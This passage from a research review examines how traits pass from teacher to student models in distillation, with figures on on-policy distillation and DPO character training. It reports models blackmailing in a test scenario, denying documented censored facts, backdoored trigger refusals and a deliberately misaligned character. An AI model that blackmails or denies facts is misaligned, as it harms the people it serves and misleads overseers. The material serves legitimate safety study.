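Another explanation is that Gemini 3 Flash learned about a "Gemini" character from descriptions in its pretraining data, and SFT merely teaches the model that it is this character. If so, all of Gemini's known habits should appear together. In the experiment, however, the model showed one trait more strongly than its teacher, another less strongly, and a third at nearly the same level whichever teacher it was trained on. The team takes this as evidence against any single quantity of "Gemini-ness".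 More complicated versions of the explanation, in which different prompts bring out different parts of the character, are harder to rule out.

Two explanations remain fairly plausible. The answers left after filtering may contain traces of the trait too mild for the filter to catch, and the student may generalise from these traces to stronger forms. Or the student may infer from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant would have written them, and that sort of assistant also blackmails or doubts the date. Date doubt rose smoothly in the random mixtures, which fits both explanations, although the team regards it as mild support for the second.

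Deleting training examples can work, as another research group found with OLMo 3. The group fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples and scored how much each one likely contributed to a habit, such as presenting both sides of an issue. For most habits, removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the main exception. The same methods worked in a control experiment that mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A language-model judge identified 97% of the bad advice, and removing that advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

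Filters therefore seem to work when a few identifiable examples carry a trait and to fail when nearly all examples do. In the OLMo study, training on coding problems alone brought out many of the habits. The group suspects that the model had learned most of them before SFT, in an intermediate training stage that already contained assistant-like text. Such earlier learning can't fully explain Gemini's blackmail, which depended on which model wrote the SFT answers.

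### A replication with open models

An independent researcher repeated part of the Gemini work with open-weight models. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts from the same OLMo source, and the students trained on those answers with LoRA. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, so subliminal learning is again an unlikely cause.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already gone through chat training. The researcher also tested whether models deny documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In that test, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small pretrained model from Meta. The score is the share of documented facts that a model actively denies across 90 questions.

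| Trait and training answers | Start (%) | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, all answers | 4.7 | 93–100 | 25.8 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Blackmail, 844 role-play prompts deleted | 4.7 | 93–100 | 26.2 | 0.23–0.24 |
| Blackmail, the same 844 answered by another model | 4.7 | 93–100 | 8.7 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Denial of facts, China-related answers filtered out | about 1 | 44 | about 35 | 0.79 |
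| Denial of facts, 660 China-related prompts added, answered by the teacher | about 1 | 44 | 48 | 1.09 |
| Denial of facts, the same 660 answered by an honest model | about 1 | 44 | about 5 | 0.09 |

The finding that replicates best is that deleting the role-play prompts has a different effect from replacing their answers. Deleting the prompts, which made up only 4.2% of the data, left the blackmail rate unchanged. Replacing their answers with ones from the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails in 2% of its own rollouts, removed about four fifths of the increase over the starting level.

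Gemini 3 Flash ended up blackmailing more often than its teachers, but this overshoot did not replicate in Nemotron, whose blackmail rate rose less than a quarter of the way to its teacher's. Differences between the settings could explain this. Nemotron's teacher blackmails in nearly every rollout, which leaves almost no room for an overshoot, and Nemotron's earlier chat training may have made the new behavior harder to instill. Nemotron's blackmail rate was between 21% and 31% across three training runs, so the undershoot isn't specific to one run.

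Other students rarely or never blackmailed. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on answers from the same teacher, did so in 0–1% of its rollouts, and Llama-3.2-3B in at most 1 of 30. Llama's result means little, because almost half of its outputs in the scenario turned into gibberish. Qwen's result is more informative because the model engaged with the scenario. It handled the email tools unreliably, but so did Nemotron. In one transcript, Qwen read the emails about the affair, dismissed them as a personal matter and wrote only about the company's strategy. A lack of competence at the scenario therefore explains some failures of transfer, but probably not all.

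The denial of facts transferred more completely. A classifier found only 4 answers on China-sensitive subjects among the 20,000, too few for their removal to matter much, and the student still denied about 35% of the facts. Adding 660 China-related prompts, answered by the teacher, raised this to 48%. That is four points above the teacher's rate, but with only 90 questions, the difference is too small to count as an overshoot.

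Having an honest model answer the same 660 prompts brought the rate down to about 5%, though the researcher compares such repairs to a game of whack-a-mole. The drop overstates how well the repair worked, because the added prompts cover the same subject as the test. The ordinary answers that taught the student to deny facts were still in the training data, and they might still affect its honesty on subjects the 660 prompts don't cover.

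The replication's results for negative emotion differ from those of the Gemini experiments. Students trained on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which expresses a lot of negative emotion, scored higher than a student trained on a Llama model's answers to the same prompts, even after a filter had removed every answer with any visible negative emotion. The teacher can therefore affect this trait in a student, at least when the teacher has it to an unusual degree. The student's emotion was much milder than Gemma's, averaging 0.68 on the ten-point scale after filtering.

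The same experiment tested whether the student acted like Gemma only because it thought it was Gemma. The researcher removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names, then trained a new student on the rest. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion. This is evidence against explanations that depend on the model's name, but the student could still have inferred a character without naming it.

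It is still unclear whether models from outside Google doubt the date. The researcher found no such doubt in 704 rollouts from eight candidate teacher models, but the test may have been too weak, since it also found none in three newer Gemini models that might have shown it.

### What a filter can miss

All this evidence comes from informal posts and only a few models. Its weakest point is the claim that filtering removed everything related to the trait, which depends on how well the filter worked.

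For negative emotion, the researcher checked this by combining several passes of the judge, which raised the number of deleted answers from 1,011 to 1,988. The student's score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Of the additional answers, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10, so the stricter filter mostly removed borderline cases. Traces too faint for any judge to detect could still remain. The filter for China-related answers has a similar gap because it did not target politics in general. Early follow-up work suggests that broader political answers may cause some of the effect.

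A filter can also leave behind differences unrelated to the visible trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a classifier that used only word counts could perfectly separate a biased teacher's filtered plans from those of the original model. The biased teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, and the original model's averaged about 65. The filter also changed which prompts remained, removing 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's output, depending on the trait, but hardly any from the controls. With larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the trait still passed to the students, so transfer didn't require heavy removal.

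Not every trait transfers to the student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse almost every request containing a particular trigger. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text acquired little of this behaviour, while students trained on token probabilities could acquire substantially more. Broader traits, such as behaviour associated with benchmarks, did transfer through sampled text. Like the backdoored refusals, blackmail appears only in a rare situation, but if the team is right about role-play, the propensity behind it shows up in many ordinary answers.

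The training prompts also matter. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, written by cgorlla for the company CTGT, reported that a trait much like the denial of facts did not transfer. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the students were versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, trained on finance problems. CTGT compared answers to 152 matched pairs of questions, on subjects such as the Great Leap Forward in China and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the core political pairs, the gap between the teacher's treatment of Chinese and other subjects was 45 points out of 100. Every student's gap stayed within 1 point of that of the model it started from. If that model treated both kinds of subject alike, the transfer ratio is at most about 0.02.

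Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presents CTGT's findings as undercutting US government fears that Chinese open models could spread Chinese political ideas. Readers of CTGT's announcement objected that nobody should expect training on finance problems to pass on censorship. CTGT replied that the test is realistic because companies usually distil for narrow tasks. That is fair, but the result covers only such tasks. The training sets were also tiny, with 176 on-policy examples and 181 completions for SFT. By comparison, Llama-3.2-3B learned to deny about a third of the documented facts after training on 20,000 general answers.

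## Small agents that overtake their teacher and then fall back

The Gemini experiments tested each student only after training, so they can't show whether it had been further above or below its teacher earlier. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, tested small agents every five updates as they learned household tasks from larger models. One student started far below its teacher, rose well above it, and then lost about two thirds of its lead as training continued. The agents learned through on-policy distillation, which developers adopted partly to keep students from drifting from their teachers.

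### One round of on-policy distillation

Each round has four steps.

1. The student, with its current weights, writes a complete response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response. At every position, it gives its probabilities for the next token after the text so far. It writes nothing itself.
3. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the student's own, usually by KL divergence, and averages the result over the positions.
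4. It treats the text as fixed and adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce that average. The updated student then writes new responses.

Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of compute, so many developers use only the token that the student wrote. They weight it by log[teacher(token) / student(token)]. If the student gave its token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 20%, the weight is log 0.4, or −0.92, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the weight is +0.47 and the token becomes more likely. Averaged over many samples, these updates push the student in the same direction as reverse KL over the whole vocabulary.

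*PolicyAlign* (2026) uses on-policy distillation for safety training, because a student that trains only on fixed text gets no practice in continuing text it wrote itself. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides some evidence that this works. It distils SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, into SmolLM2-1.7B, which had standard pretraining. On-policy distillation brought the student closest to the teacher's resistance to attacks. Distillation on teacher-written text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

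### Above the teacher in mid-training

Zhong and colleagues paired Gemma-4-E4B with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma teacher and Qwen3.5-2B with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent receives a goal such as "heat some apple and put it in sidetable" and types actions one at a time. The other two benchmarks simulate online shopping and science experiments. The table gives success rates in percent and the transfer ratio calculated from them.

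| Student and tasks | Start | Teacher | Best checkpoint | End | Ratio at best | Ratio at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, household | 16.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Gemma, shopping | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 1.59 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, science | 22.6 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, household | 11.6 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, shopping | 7.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
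| Qwen, science | 6.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

Zhong and colleagues found that the student overtook its teacher and then fell back in 9 of 11 runs, counting variants of the method. The final Qwen student was almost level with its teacher on household tasks, so someone who tested only that version might conclude that it had simply learned to imitate.

The best checkpoint is the one with the highest test score, so luck inflates the peaks a little. Qwen's two-point lead on 180 science tasks could easily be noise, but Gemma's 13.9-point lead on 274 household tasks is much too large to be noise. The leads were also unintended. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes an extrapolation factor that developers can use to push a student past its teacher on purpose, but ordinary on-policy distillation has no such factor.

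Each student's lead came mostly from tasks that its own teacher usually failed. On these tasks, the Gemma teacher succeeded 4.7% of the time and the Qwen teacher 16.0%, while each student at its peak succeeded 57.4% of the time. Both students still solved more than 93% of the tasks that their teachers usually solved. By the end of training, success on the tasks the teachers usually failed had fallen to 38.8% for the Gemma student and 30.9% for the Qwen student, while success on the other tasks had changed much less.

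### The gradient that removes correct choices

A short derivation shows why imitation can cost a student its own correct choices. Let z(v) be the raw score, or logit, that the student gives to token v. Its probability is p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where u runs over the vocabulary. If q stands for the teacher's probabilities, the forward KL divergence is

Σ q(u) log q(u) − Σ q(u) z(u) + log Σ exp(z(u)).

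The first term doesn't depend on the student. Differentiating the second with respect to z(v) gives −q(v), and differentiating the third gives p(v). The gradient is therefore

p(v) − q(v).

Gradient descent moves the score against the gradient, so the score falls whenever the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does. The formula doesn't depend on whether the token was right. If the student gives a correct action 90% and the teacher gives it 60%, the downward push is 0.3, the same as for a mistake with those probabilities.

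A lower score usually, but not always, means a lower probability. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the student assigns 40%, 59% and 1% to three tokens and the teacher assigns 39%, 31% and 30%. The student already favours the first token more than the teacher does, but that token's probability initially rises because the second token loses so much.

Early in training, such losses matter less than the mistakes the teacher corrects. In one Qwen episode, the student had to heat an apple but at first almost never went to the microwave. By update 15, the probability of "go to microwave" had risen from 0.00009 to 0.87, and the student began to complete the task. Meanwhile, the probability of the correct action "heat apple" fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave it a probability of only 0.076. This drop did no harm yet, since the student still usually chose that action.

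The same thing happened across many episodes. Zhong and colleagues took successful Qwen episodes from update 11 and identified the actions the teacher strongly disfavoured. By update 15, 82.7% of those actions had lost at least half their probability, yet overall success had risen from 52.1% to 86.1%. After the peak, Qwen still gained the equivalent of 85.7 tasks between checkpoints but lost 100.7. The net loss of 15 tasks out of 274 matches its fall of about 5 points.

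Zhong and colleagues also looked at the 25 household tasks that Qwen solved at its peak but could no longer solve by the end. For each task, they found the action on the successful path whose probability fell most. The teacher disfavoured 92% of these actions, and 22 of the 25 lost at least half their probability within five updates. Picking the action that fell most guarantees a large fall, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves. A comparison with tasks that Qwen could still solve is more useful. In the median case, the corresponding action became 7 times less likely on those tasks and 41 times less likely on the lost ones.

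### A model with two decisions

Zhong and colleagues reduce the pattern to an episode with two decisions, both of which the agent must get right. Let p₁ and p₂ be the student's chances of getting them right, and q₁ and q₂ the teacher's. The student succeeds with probability p₁p₂. Under the gradient above, each chance changes at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ),

where λᵢ sets how fast training changes that decision. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) converts a change in the score into a change in probability.

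In their example, the teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 68.9% of episodes, like the Gemma teacher. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second, which gives 9.9% success. The first decision changes slowly (λ₁ = 0.025) and the second quickly (λ₂ = 1). Solving the equations gives this course:

| Time | First decision | Second decision | Success | Imitation loss |
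|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9% | 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 49% | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 79% | 0.33 |
| 49 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 82.0% | 0.30 |
| 460 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 79% | 0.10 |
| 770 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 75% | 0.02 |
| 1,220 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 71% | 0.002 |

The student overtakes the teacher because it learns the second decision before it has lost its advantage on the first. After that, further training only reduces the advantage, and the student's success rate falls towards 68.9%.

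The imitation loss adds the gaps between student and teacher on the two decisions, and it falls throughout training because both gaps keep shrinking. It falls when the student rises from 10% to 83% on the second decision, and also when it drops from 99% to 85% on the first. The chance of success is the product of the student's chances on the two decisions, so the rise increases it and the drop reduces it. A developer who watched only the loss would see steady progress even while success was falling.

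The student can overtake the teacher in this way only if it starts out better at one of the two decisions. If it starts at or below the teacher's level on both, it stays there, so its success never exceeds the teacher's. It must also lose its advantage more slowly than it overcomes its weakness.

Zhong and colleagues chose the model's rates for illustration, and the real runs differ from it in two ways. When the model's student peaks, it has lost almost nothing on its strong decision, whereas the real students were already losing correct choices quickly. The model's student also has its strength from the start, whereas many of Gemma's useful departures from its teacher appeared during training. In a run that protected these departures, their median probability rose from 0.002 to 0.88. The model's two decisions are independent, so its student can't rise above the teacher on a decision where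 it began below. The real strengths probably came from updates on other decisions, which change the same weights.

Gemma's results on tasks that involve looking at an object under a lamp don't fit the model either. Its success rate rose from 20.4% to 74.2% and then fell to 28.0%, well below the teacher's 46.2%. The transfer ratio fell from about 2.1 to 0.3, although the student still outperformed its teacher on household tasks overall.

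Copying the teacher at a single decision can also reduce a student's loss while making it succeed less often. Suppose the student chooses equally often between its own method, which it completes 80% of the time, and the teacher's method, which the student completes 30% of the time, so that it succeeds in 55% of attempts. If the teacher uses its own method 80% of the time and the student copies that choice exactly, the loss at that decision drops to zero and the student's success rate drops to 40%. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, that a small step towards the teacher lowers the student's expected success whenever the teacher tends to favour the options that the student is worse at finishing.

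### Shielding successful choices

Zhong and colleagues' remedy drops the teacher's signal for an action if the episode succeeded and the teacher gives the action less probability than the student does. If the action's probability is also below 50%, the remedy pushes it back up. For all other actions, the student learns from the teacher as before.

With this change, the Gemma student finished at 88.9% on household tasks instead of 73.7%, and the Qwen student at 91.0% instead of 80.7%. In all six settings, the final student beat both its teacher and the best checkpoint of ordinary on-policy distillation, although Gemma's lead over its teacher on the science tasks was only 0.6 points. On the household tasks that the teachers usually failed, the final success rate was 75.2% for Gemma and 71.0% for Qwen, above the earlier peaks of 57.4%.

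Ignoring the teacher on these actions produced most of the gain. By itself it brought Gemma to 87.0%, while the upward push alone left Gemma at 72.6%. The push is weak because it acts only when the student chooses the action. For a single decision with two options, let p be the student's probability of choosing the action and q the teacher's. On average, the teacher pulls p down by p − q and the push raises it by p(1 − p), so the two balance when p² = q. If the teacher gives the action 16%, the student settles at 40% and never reaches the 50% floor.

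This experiment supports the proposed mechanism better than tracing individual actions does, because it removes the suspected cause and the fallback mostly disappears. The remedy does use information that ordinary distillation lacks, which is whether each episode succeeded, but other uses of that information helped less. Rewarding successful actions while keeping the teacher's full signal brought Qwen to 84.4% on household tasks, and reinforcement learning on success alone brought it to 85.2%.

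Simpler fixes also fell short. With reverse KL, Qwen peaked at 84.7% and ended at 82.5%. With a lower learning rate, it fell further, from 83.5% to 77.0%. Stopping early can at best preserve the peak, and different skills peak at different times. Gemma did best on looking tasks at update 15 and on cooling and heating tasks at update 30.

Xu and colleagues keep every correction from the teacher but give more weight to those that agree with the outcome. They report that students trained this way on mathematics scored higher than students trained with standard on-policy distillation, by an average of 3.5 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

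### Repetition that the teacher hardly ever writes

On household tasks, imitation made the students lose good choices that their teachers didn't share. It can also give a student bad habits that its teacher doesn't have. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares runs that worked with one that failed. In a run that worked, JustRL-1.5B taught the model it had been made from by reinforcement learning. In the run that failed, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Both runs used the weight on the student's own tokens and lasted 100 rounds. The table gives results on competition mathematics.

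| Model | Correct | Average length (thousand tokens) | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 9.3 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11.2 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9.7 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 3.1 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1.2 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8.2 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

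The first student closed most of the gap in accuracy, and the second closed about a quarter of it. The second student's answers also became longer than the teacher's, with a transfer ratio of about 3.7 that would have been higher without the token limit. It also wrote more severely repetitive answers, although the teacher wrote none.

The training loss settled normally in both runs. The problem was how the Qwen teacher scored text that it would not have written. Cui and colleagues collected responses from each student before distillation and ranked them by the average weight the teacher gave their tokens. With the JustRL teacher, the highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct. With the Qwen teacher, they were longer and more repetitive, and hardly any were correct. A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. A teacher may never start repeating a line itself, but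 once a line has appeared ten times, it will give an eleventh copy a high probability.

Training then made these responses common. To measure how closely the student had adopted the teacher's ranking, Cui and colleagues compared how training changed the log-probability of the original responses that the teacher scored highest and lowest. The difference in favour of the highest-scored responses was 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the failed one. By this measure, the failed student had learned its teacher's preferences far more thoroughly than the successful one.

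Two changes helped without altering the teacher. When Cui and colleagues excluded responses that reached the length limit from training, the student recovered from its repetition, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the responses remained. Starting with a student that had already gone through SFT avoided the collapse and gave an accuracy of 16.4%, although that student was also stronger at the start. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, excluding the cut-off responses gave a gain of only 0.5 points.

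Agreement with a teacher's internal activations can reveal little about how well a student performs. In a related experiment, *LastOPD* (2026) trains students to match those activations. One collapsed student agreed with its teacher's last layer almost as well as a successful student did (0.62 against 0.63), but it scored 12.12 in the final test, while the successful student scored 58.95.

Cui and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation changes the likelihood of responses the student already produces and does not add abilities. After extra sampling and a check by hand, they found no competition problem that only a trained student could solve. The original student solved 73 problems at least once, while the trained students solved 65 and 63. The comparison favours the original because it got up to 1,024 attempts on disputed problems, while the trained students got 256.

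The conclusion doesn't hold for every task. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports synthetic experiments in which four students went from almost no correct answers on a new skill to more than 95% correct. When the answers depended on facts the students had never seen, accuracy stayed at or below about 30%. The type of training signal may also matter. Comparing the student with the teacher over the whole vocabulary can raise the probability of a token the student almost never writes, as it did with "go to microwave". A signal that only weights the tokens the student writes can't do this until the student writes that token.

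### Closer to the teacher and further from the truth

A teacher is itself an imperfect copy of something, such as the way good human writers summarise an article. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student can get closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher was meant to copy, which they call teacher hacking. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so they used a third model, the oracle, as the ground truth.

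The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. The teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) first trained on a set of the oracle's answers. The student then trained for 50 passes on the teacher's token probabilities for 200,000 prompts that asked for summaries of news articles. Throughout this training, Tiapkin and colleagues measured the KL divergence between student and teacher and between student and oracle on held-out prompts.

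When trained on a fixed set of teacher-written answers, the student kept moving closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle first shrank and then grew. In ordinary overfitting, a model gets worse at its own training objective on new prompts. Here, the student kept improving at that objective, so the problem was visible only in the comparison with the oracle. Results were similar for translation and instruction following, and with other measures of divergence. In one smaller student, the distance from the teacher also began to grow, which is ordinary overfitting.

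Having either the teacher or the student write new answers for every batch prevented teacher hacking, and the student moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle throughout training. Having the current student write just 10% of the batches was enough to make its distance from the oracle level off, and at 50% teacher hacking disappeared. Training for only one to three passes over the data also avoided it.

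Tiapkin and colleagues kept the amount of text the same but reduced the variety of prompts, using half as many prompts with two answers to each, or a fifth as many with five answers to each. On summaries, this left the student further from the oracle, though its distance from the teacher hardly changed. On translation, it made almost no difference, perhaps because the sentences were short and similar to begin with. Adding more answers to each prompt helped on all three tasks.

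The students of Zhong and colleagues and of Cui and colleagues also trained on fresh text in every round, yet one group fell back and the other collapsed. Fresh text stops a student from learning the chance features of one fixed sample, but it doesn't help where the teacher is worse than the student or gives high scores to bad text. Tiapkin and colleagues note that a student that starts closer to the truth than its teacher will move away from the truth by imitating the teacher. According to Zhong and colleagues, this happens on individual decisions, even when the student is much weaker overall.

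### Looking for the same curve in values

These studies measure task success and text quality, not values. But the gradient p(v) − q(v) applies to any token, including one that begins a refusal or states an opinion. A student that is more cautious than its teacher therefore loses some of its caution through imitation, just as the household agents lost correct actions. A behaviour can pass the teacher's level and then fall back only if it depends on several decisions. In the two-decision model, the probability for each decision moves straight towards the teacher's and stops there.

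Blackmail in the Gemini tests could follow this pattern, because a model must notice the opportunity and then take it. Suppose a teacher notices it in 80% of rollouts and takes it in 40% of those, for a blackmail rate of 32%. A weak student notices it in 10% and takes it in 90% of those, for a rate of 9%. If the student learns to notice the opportunity faster than it becomes less willing to take it, its blackmail rate could rise to about 72% before falling to 32%. A developer who tested the student only at the end of training would miss the peak, and one who stopped training when the student scored best on useful tasks might release it near the peak.

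Nobody appears to have published a curve that shows a student overtaking its teacher on a value and then falling back. Tang and colleagues come close. They measured students' preferences for particular animals after different amounts of on-policy distillation between copies of the same model. After about 5,000 samples, the median student's probability of naming the target animal had risen by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. The largest median gains, 16 to 43 points, came at 20,000 to 60,000 samples. Without the teacher's level on the same scale, we can't tell from these gains whether the students overtook it.

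Other papers report only the students' final results. Tang and Yen's on-policy students took on part of their teachers' attitude to harm. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used a misaligned teacher only to score students' answers to harmless prompts. The students still became misaligned, and more strongly than with SFT on the teacher's answers.

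The closest result to an overshoot in a value comes from safety training. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used copies of the student as its teacher, prompted to refuse harmful requests. During training, they had the teacher finish answers the student had begun and measured how often the results were safe. At first, the student's openings often led the teacher into unsafe answers. By step 200, the teacher gave safe answers more often when it continued the student's openings than when it answered on its own. The student's openings had apparently become safer than the teacher's, although this measures the student's own behaviour only indirectly. Training stopped at that step, and they chose the best checkpoint for their final tests, so their results would not show a later fallback.

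## Character training with preference pairs

Developers also use prompted teachers for character training, which is post-training that aims at traits such as warmth, curiosity or humour, and at the values behind them. Lambert writes in *An Introduction to Character Training* that the leading AI companies do this work, but that public research had largely left it unexplored by mid-2026. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, gave the first open recipe. The student learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a teacher playing the character and one from the student before training. Matching the teacher doesn't generally minimise the loss on such pairs, and with the paper's main setting, the minimum lies far beyond the teacher.

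### From a written character to training pairs

Maiya and colleagues start with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and sycophantic characters and a misaligned one that hides bad intentions behind helpful-sounding advice. The students were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B.

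The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. Some prompts come from a general collection, and others are meant to bring out the character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the teacher's answer to each prompt as preferred and the student's as rejected. Because the student isn't given the constitution at this stage, it has to learn the character from the difference between the answers.

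In the next and final stage, the student trains on its own writing. It is given the constitution in its system prompt, then writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as diary entries and biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT then trains the student on this text with the constitution removed. This stage made the characters more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then responded to the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier trained to recognise the 11 characters scored 0.79 out of 1 on the Llama student's continuations after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages.

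### The DPO loss and its minimum

DPO compares the student with a frozen reference model, normally the student as it was before training. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log[ s(y⁺) / p(y⁺) ] − β log[ s(y⁻) / p(y⁻) ] ).

Here s(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the current student and the reference give to response y, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to where it started, than the rejected one. The developer chooses the positive number β, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1.

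The value of σ is the predicted probability that y⁺ is the preferred response of the two, based on how the student has changed so far. Training makes these predictions as accurate as possible.

Suppose each answer either has a trait or lacks it, and the trait appears in 20% of the student's answers and 40% of the teacher's. In 100 pairs, only the teacher's answer has the trait in 32 (0.4 × 0.8), and only the student's has it in 12 (0.6 × 0.2). The answers match on the trait in the other 56. So among the 44 pairs where they differ, the preferred answer (the teacher's) has the trait in 32, or 73%.

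To predict 73%, the student must raise its log-odds of showing the trait by 0.98/β, because σ(0.98) is 0.73. The teacher's log-odds are also 0.98 above the student's starting point, so with β = 1 the student ends at the teacher's 40%. With β = 0.1, the log-odds have to rise ten times as far. A student that has reached the teacher's 40% predicts only 52%, so the loss keeps pushing its log-odds up.

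| β | Student after ideal training | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 4.0 |

The same argument works for whole responses. Let q(y) be the teacher's probability for response y. Two responses a and b come up with a preferred at a rate of q(a)p(b), and with b preferred at a rate of q(b)p(a). The share of these pairs in which a is preferred is

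q(a)p(b) / [ q(a)p(b) + q(b)p(a) ] = σ( log[ q(a)/p(a) ] − log[ q(b)/p(b) ] ).

The average loss is lowest when DPO's prediction equals this share for every a and b, which requires β log[s(y)/p(y)] to equal log[q(y)/p(y)] plus a constant. The ideal solution is therefore

s(y) ∝ p(y) × [ q(y) / p(y) ]^(1/β).

When β is below 1, ideal training exaggerates every difference between teacher and student, including ones nobody would notice. If a habit appears in 10% of the student's answers and 11% of the teacher's, ideal training with β = 0.1 makes it appear in 24% of the trained model's answers.

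The formula also predicts that students that start with less of the trait end with more of it. With β = 0.5 and a teacher at 40%, a student that starts at 20% ends at 64%, but one that starts at 30% ends at 51%. The second student is closer to the teacher at the start, so its preference pairs contain less evidence that the trait is preferred.

Calculations with a single trait can mislead, because the formula applies to whole responses and the trait is only one of their features. Suppose the trait still appears in 20% of the student's answers and 40% of the teacher's, but the teacher also uses a certain wording in 30% of its answers, none of which show the trait. The student uses that wording only 1% of the time. With β = 0.5, the ideal student uses it in 91% of its answers, and the trait falls to 8%, a transfer ratio of −0.6. A teacher from another model family is likely to have many such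 habits of phrasing.

### What stops real training earlier

The ideal solution assumes unlimited pairs, a student that can represent any distribution, and training that reaches the exact minimum of the loss. Real training runs meet none of these conditions. Maiya and colleagues trained each student on about 6 million tokens and used LoRA, which limits how the weights can change.

The loss also has two other terms. One, with a weight of 0.1, is ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers, which on its own would be minimized by an exact copy of the teacher. The other is a KL penalty for stability. The minimum of the combined loss is therefore less extreme than the formula implies.

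But limited data can also push a student further. The derivation assumes that the same response appears sometimes as preferred and sometimes as rejected, which almost never happens with answers hundreds of tokens long. If a response only appears as preferred, the loss on its pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. How far the student moves then depends largely on when the developer stops training. The student in the example passes its teacher's 40% on the way from 20% to nearly 100%, so stopping early could leave it below, level with or above its teacher.

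*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that treats the responses in an SFT dataset as preferred and the student's own as rejected. After training, the new student writes new rejected responses and the process repeats. A theorem in the paper gives the formula above, with the dataset in place of the teacher and λ in place of β, assuming that the model can represent the solution and that training finds the global minimum. The paper refers to human-annotated data, but the dialogues in its experiments came from OpenAI models, so the experiments are a form of distillation.

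SPIN's repeated rounds can show how closely real training follows the formula. For a trait that is either present or absent, each round that followed the formula exactly would multiply the difference between the student's log-odds and the target's by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 0.5 this factor is −1, so the student in the example would keep alternating between 64% and 20%. With λ = 0.1 the factor is −9, so each swing in log-odds would be nine times as large as the last.

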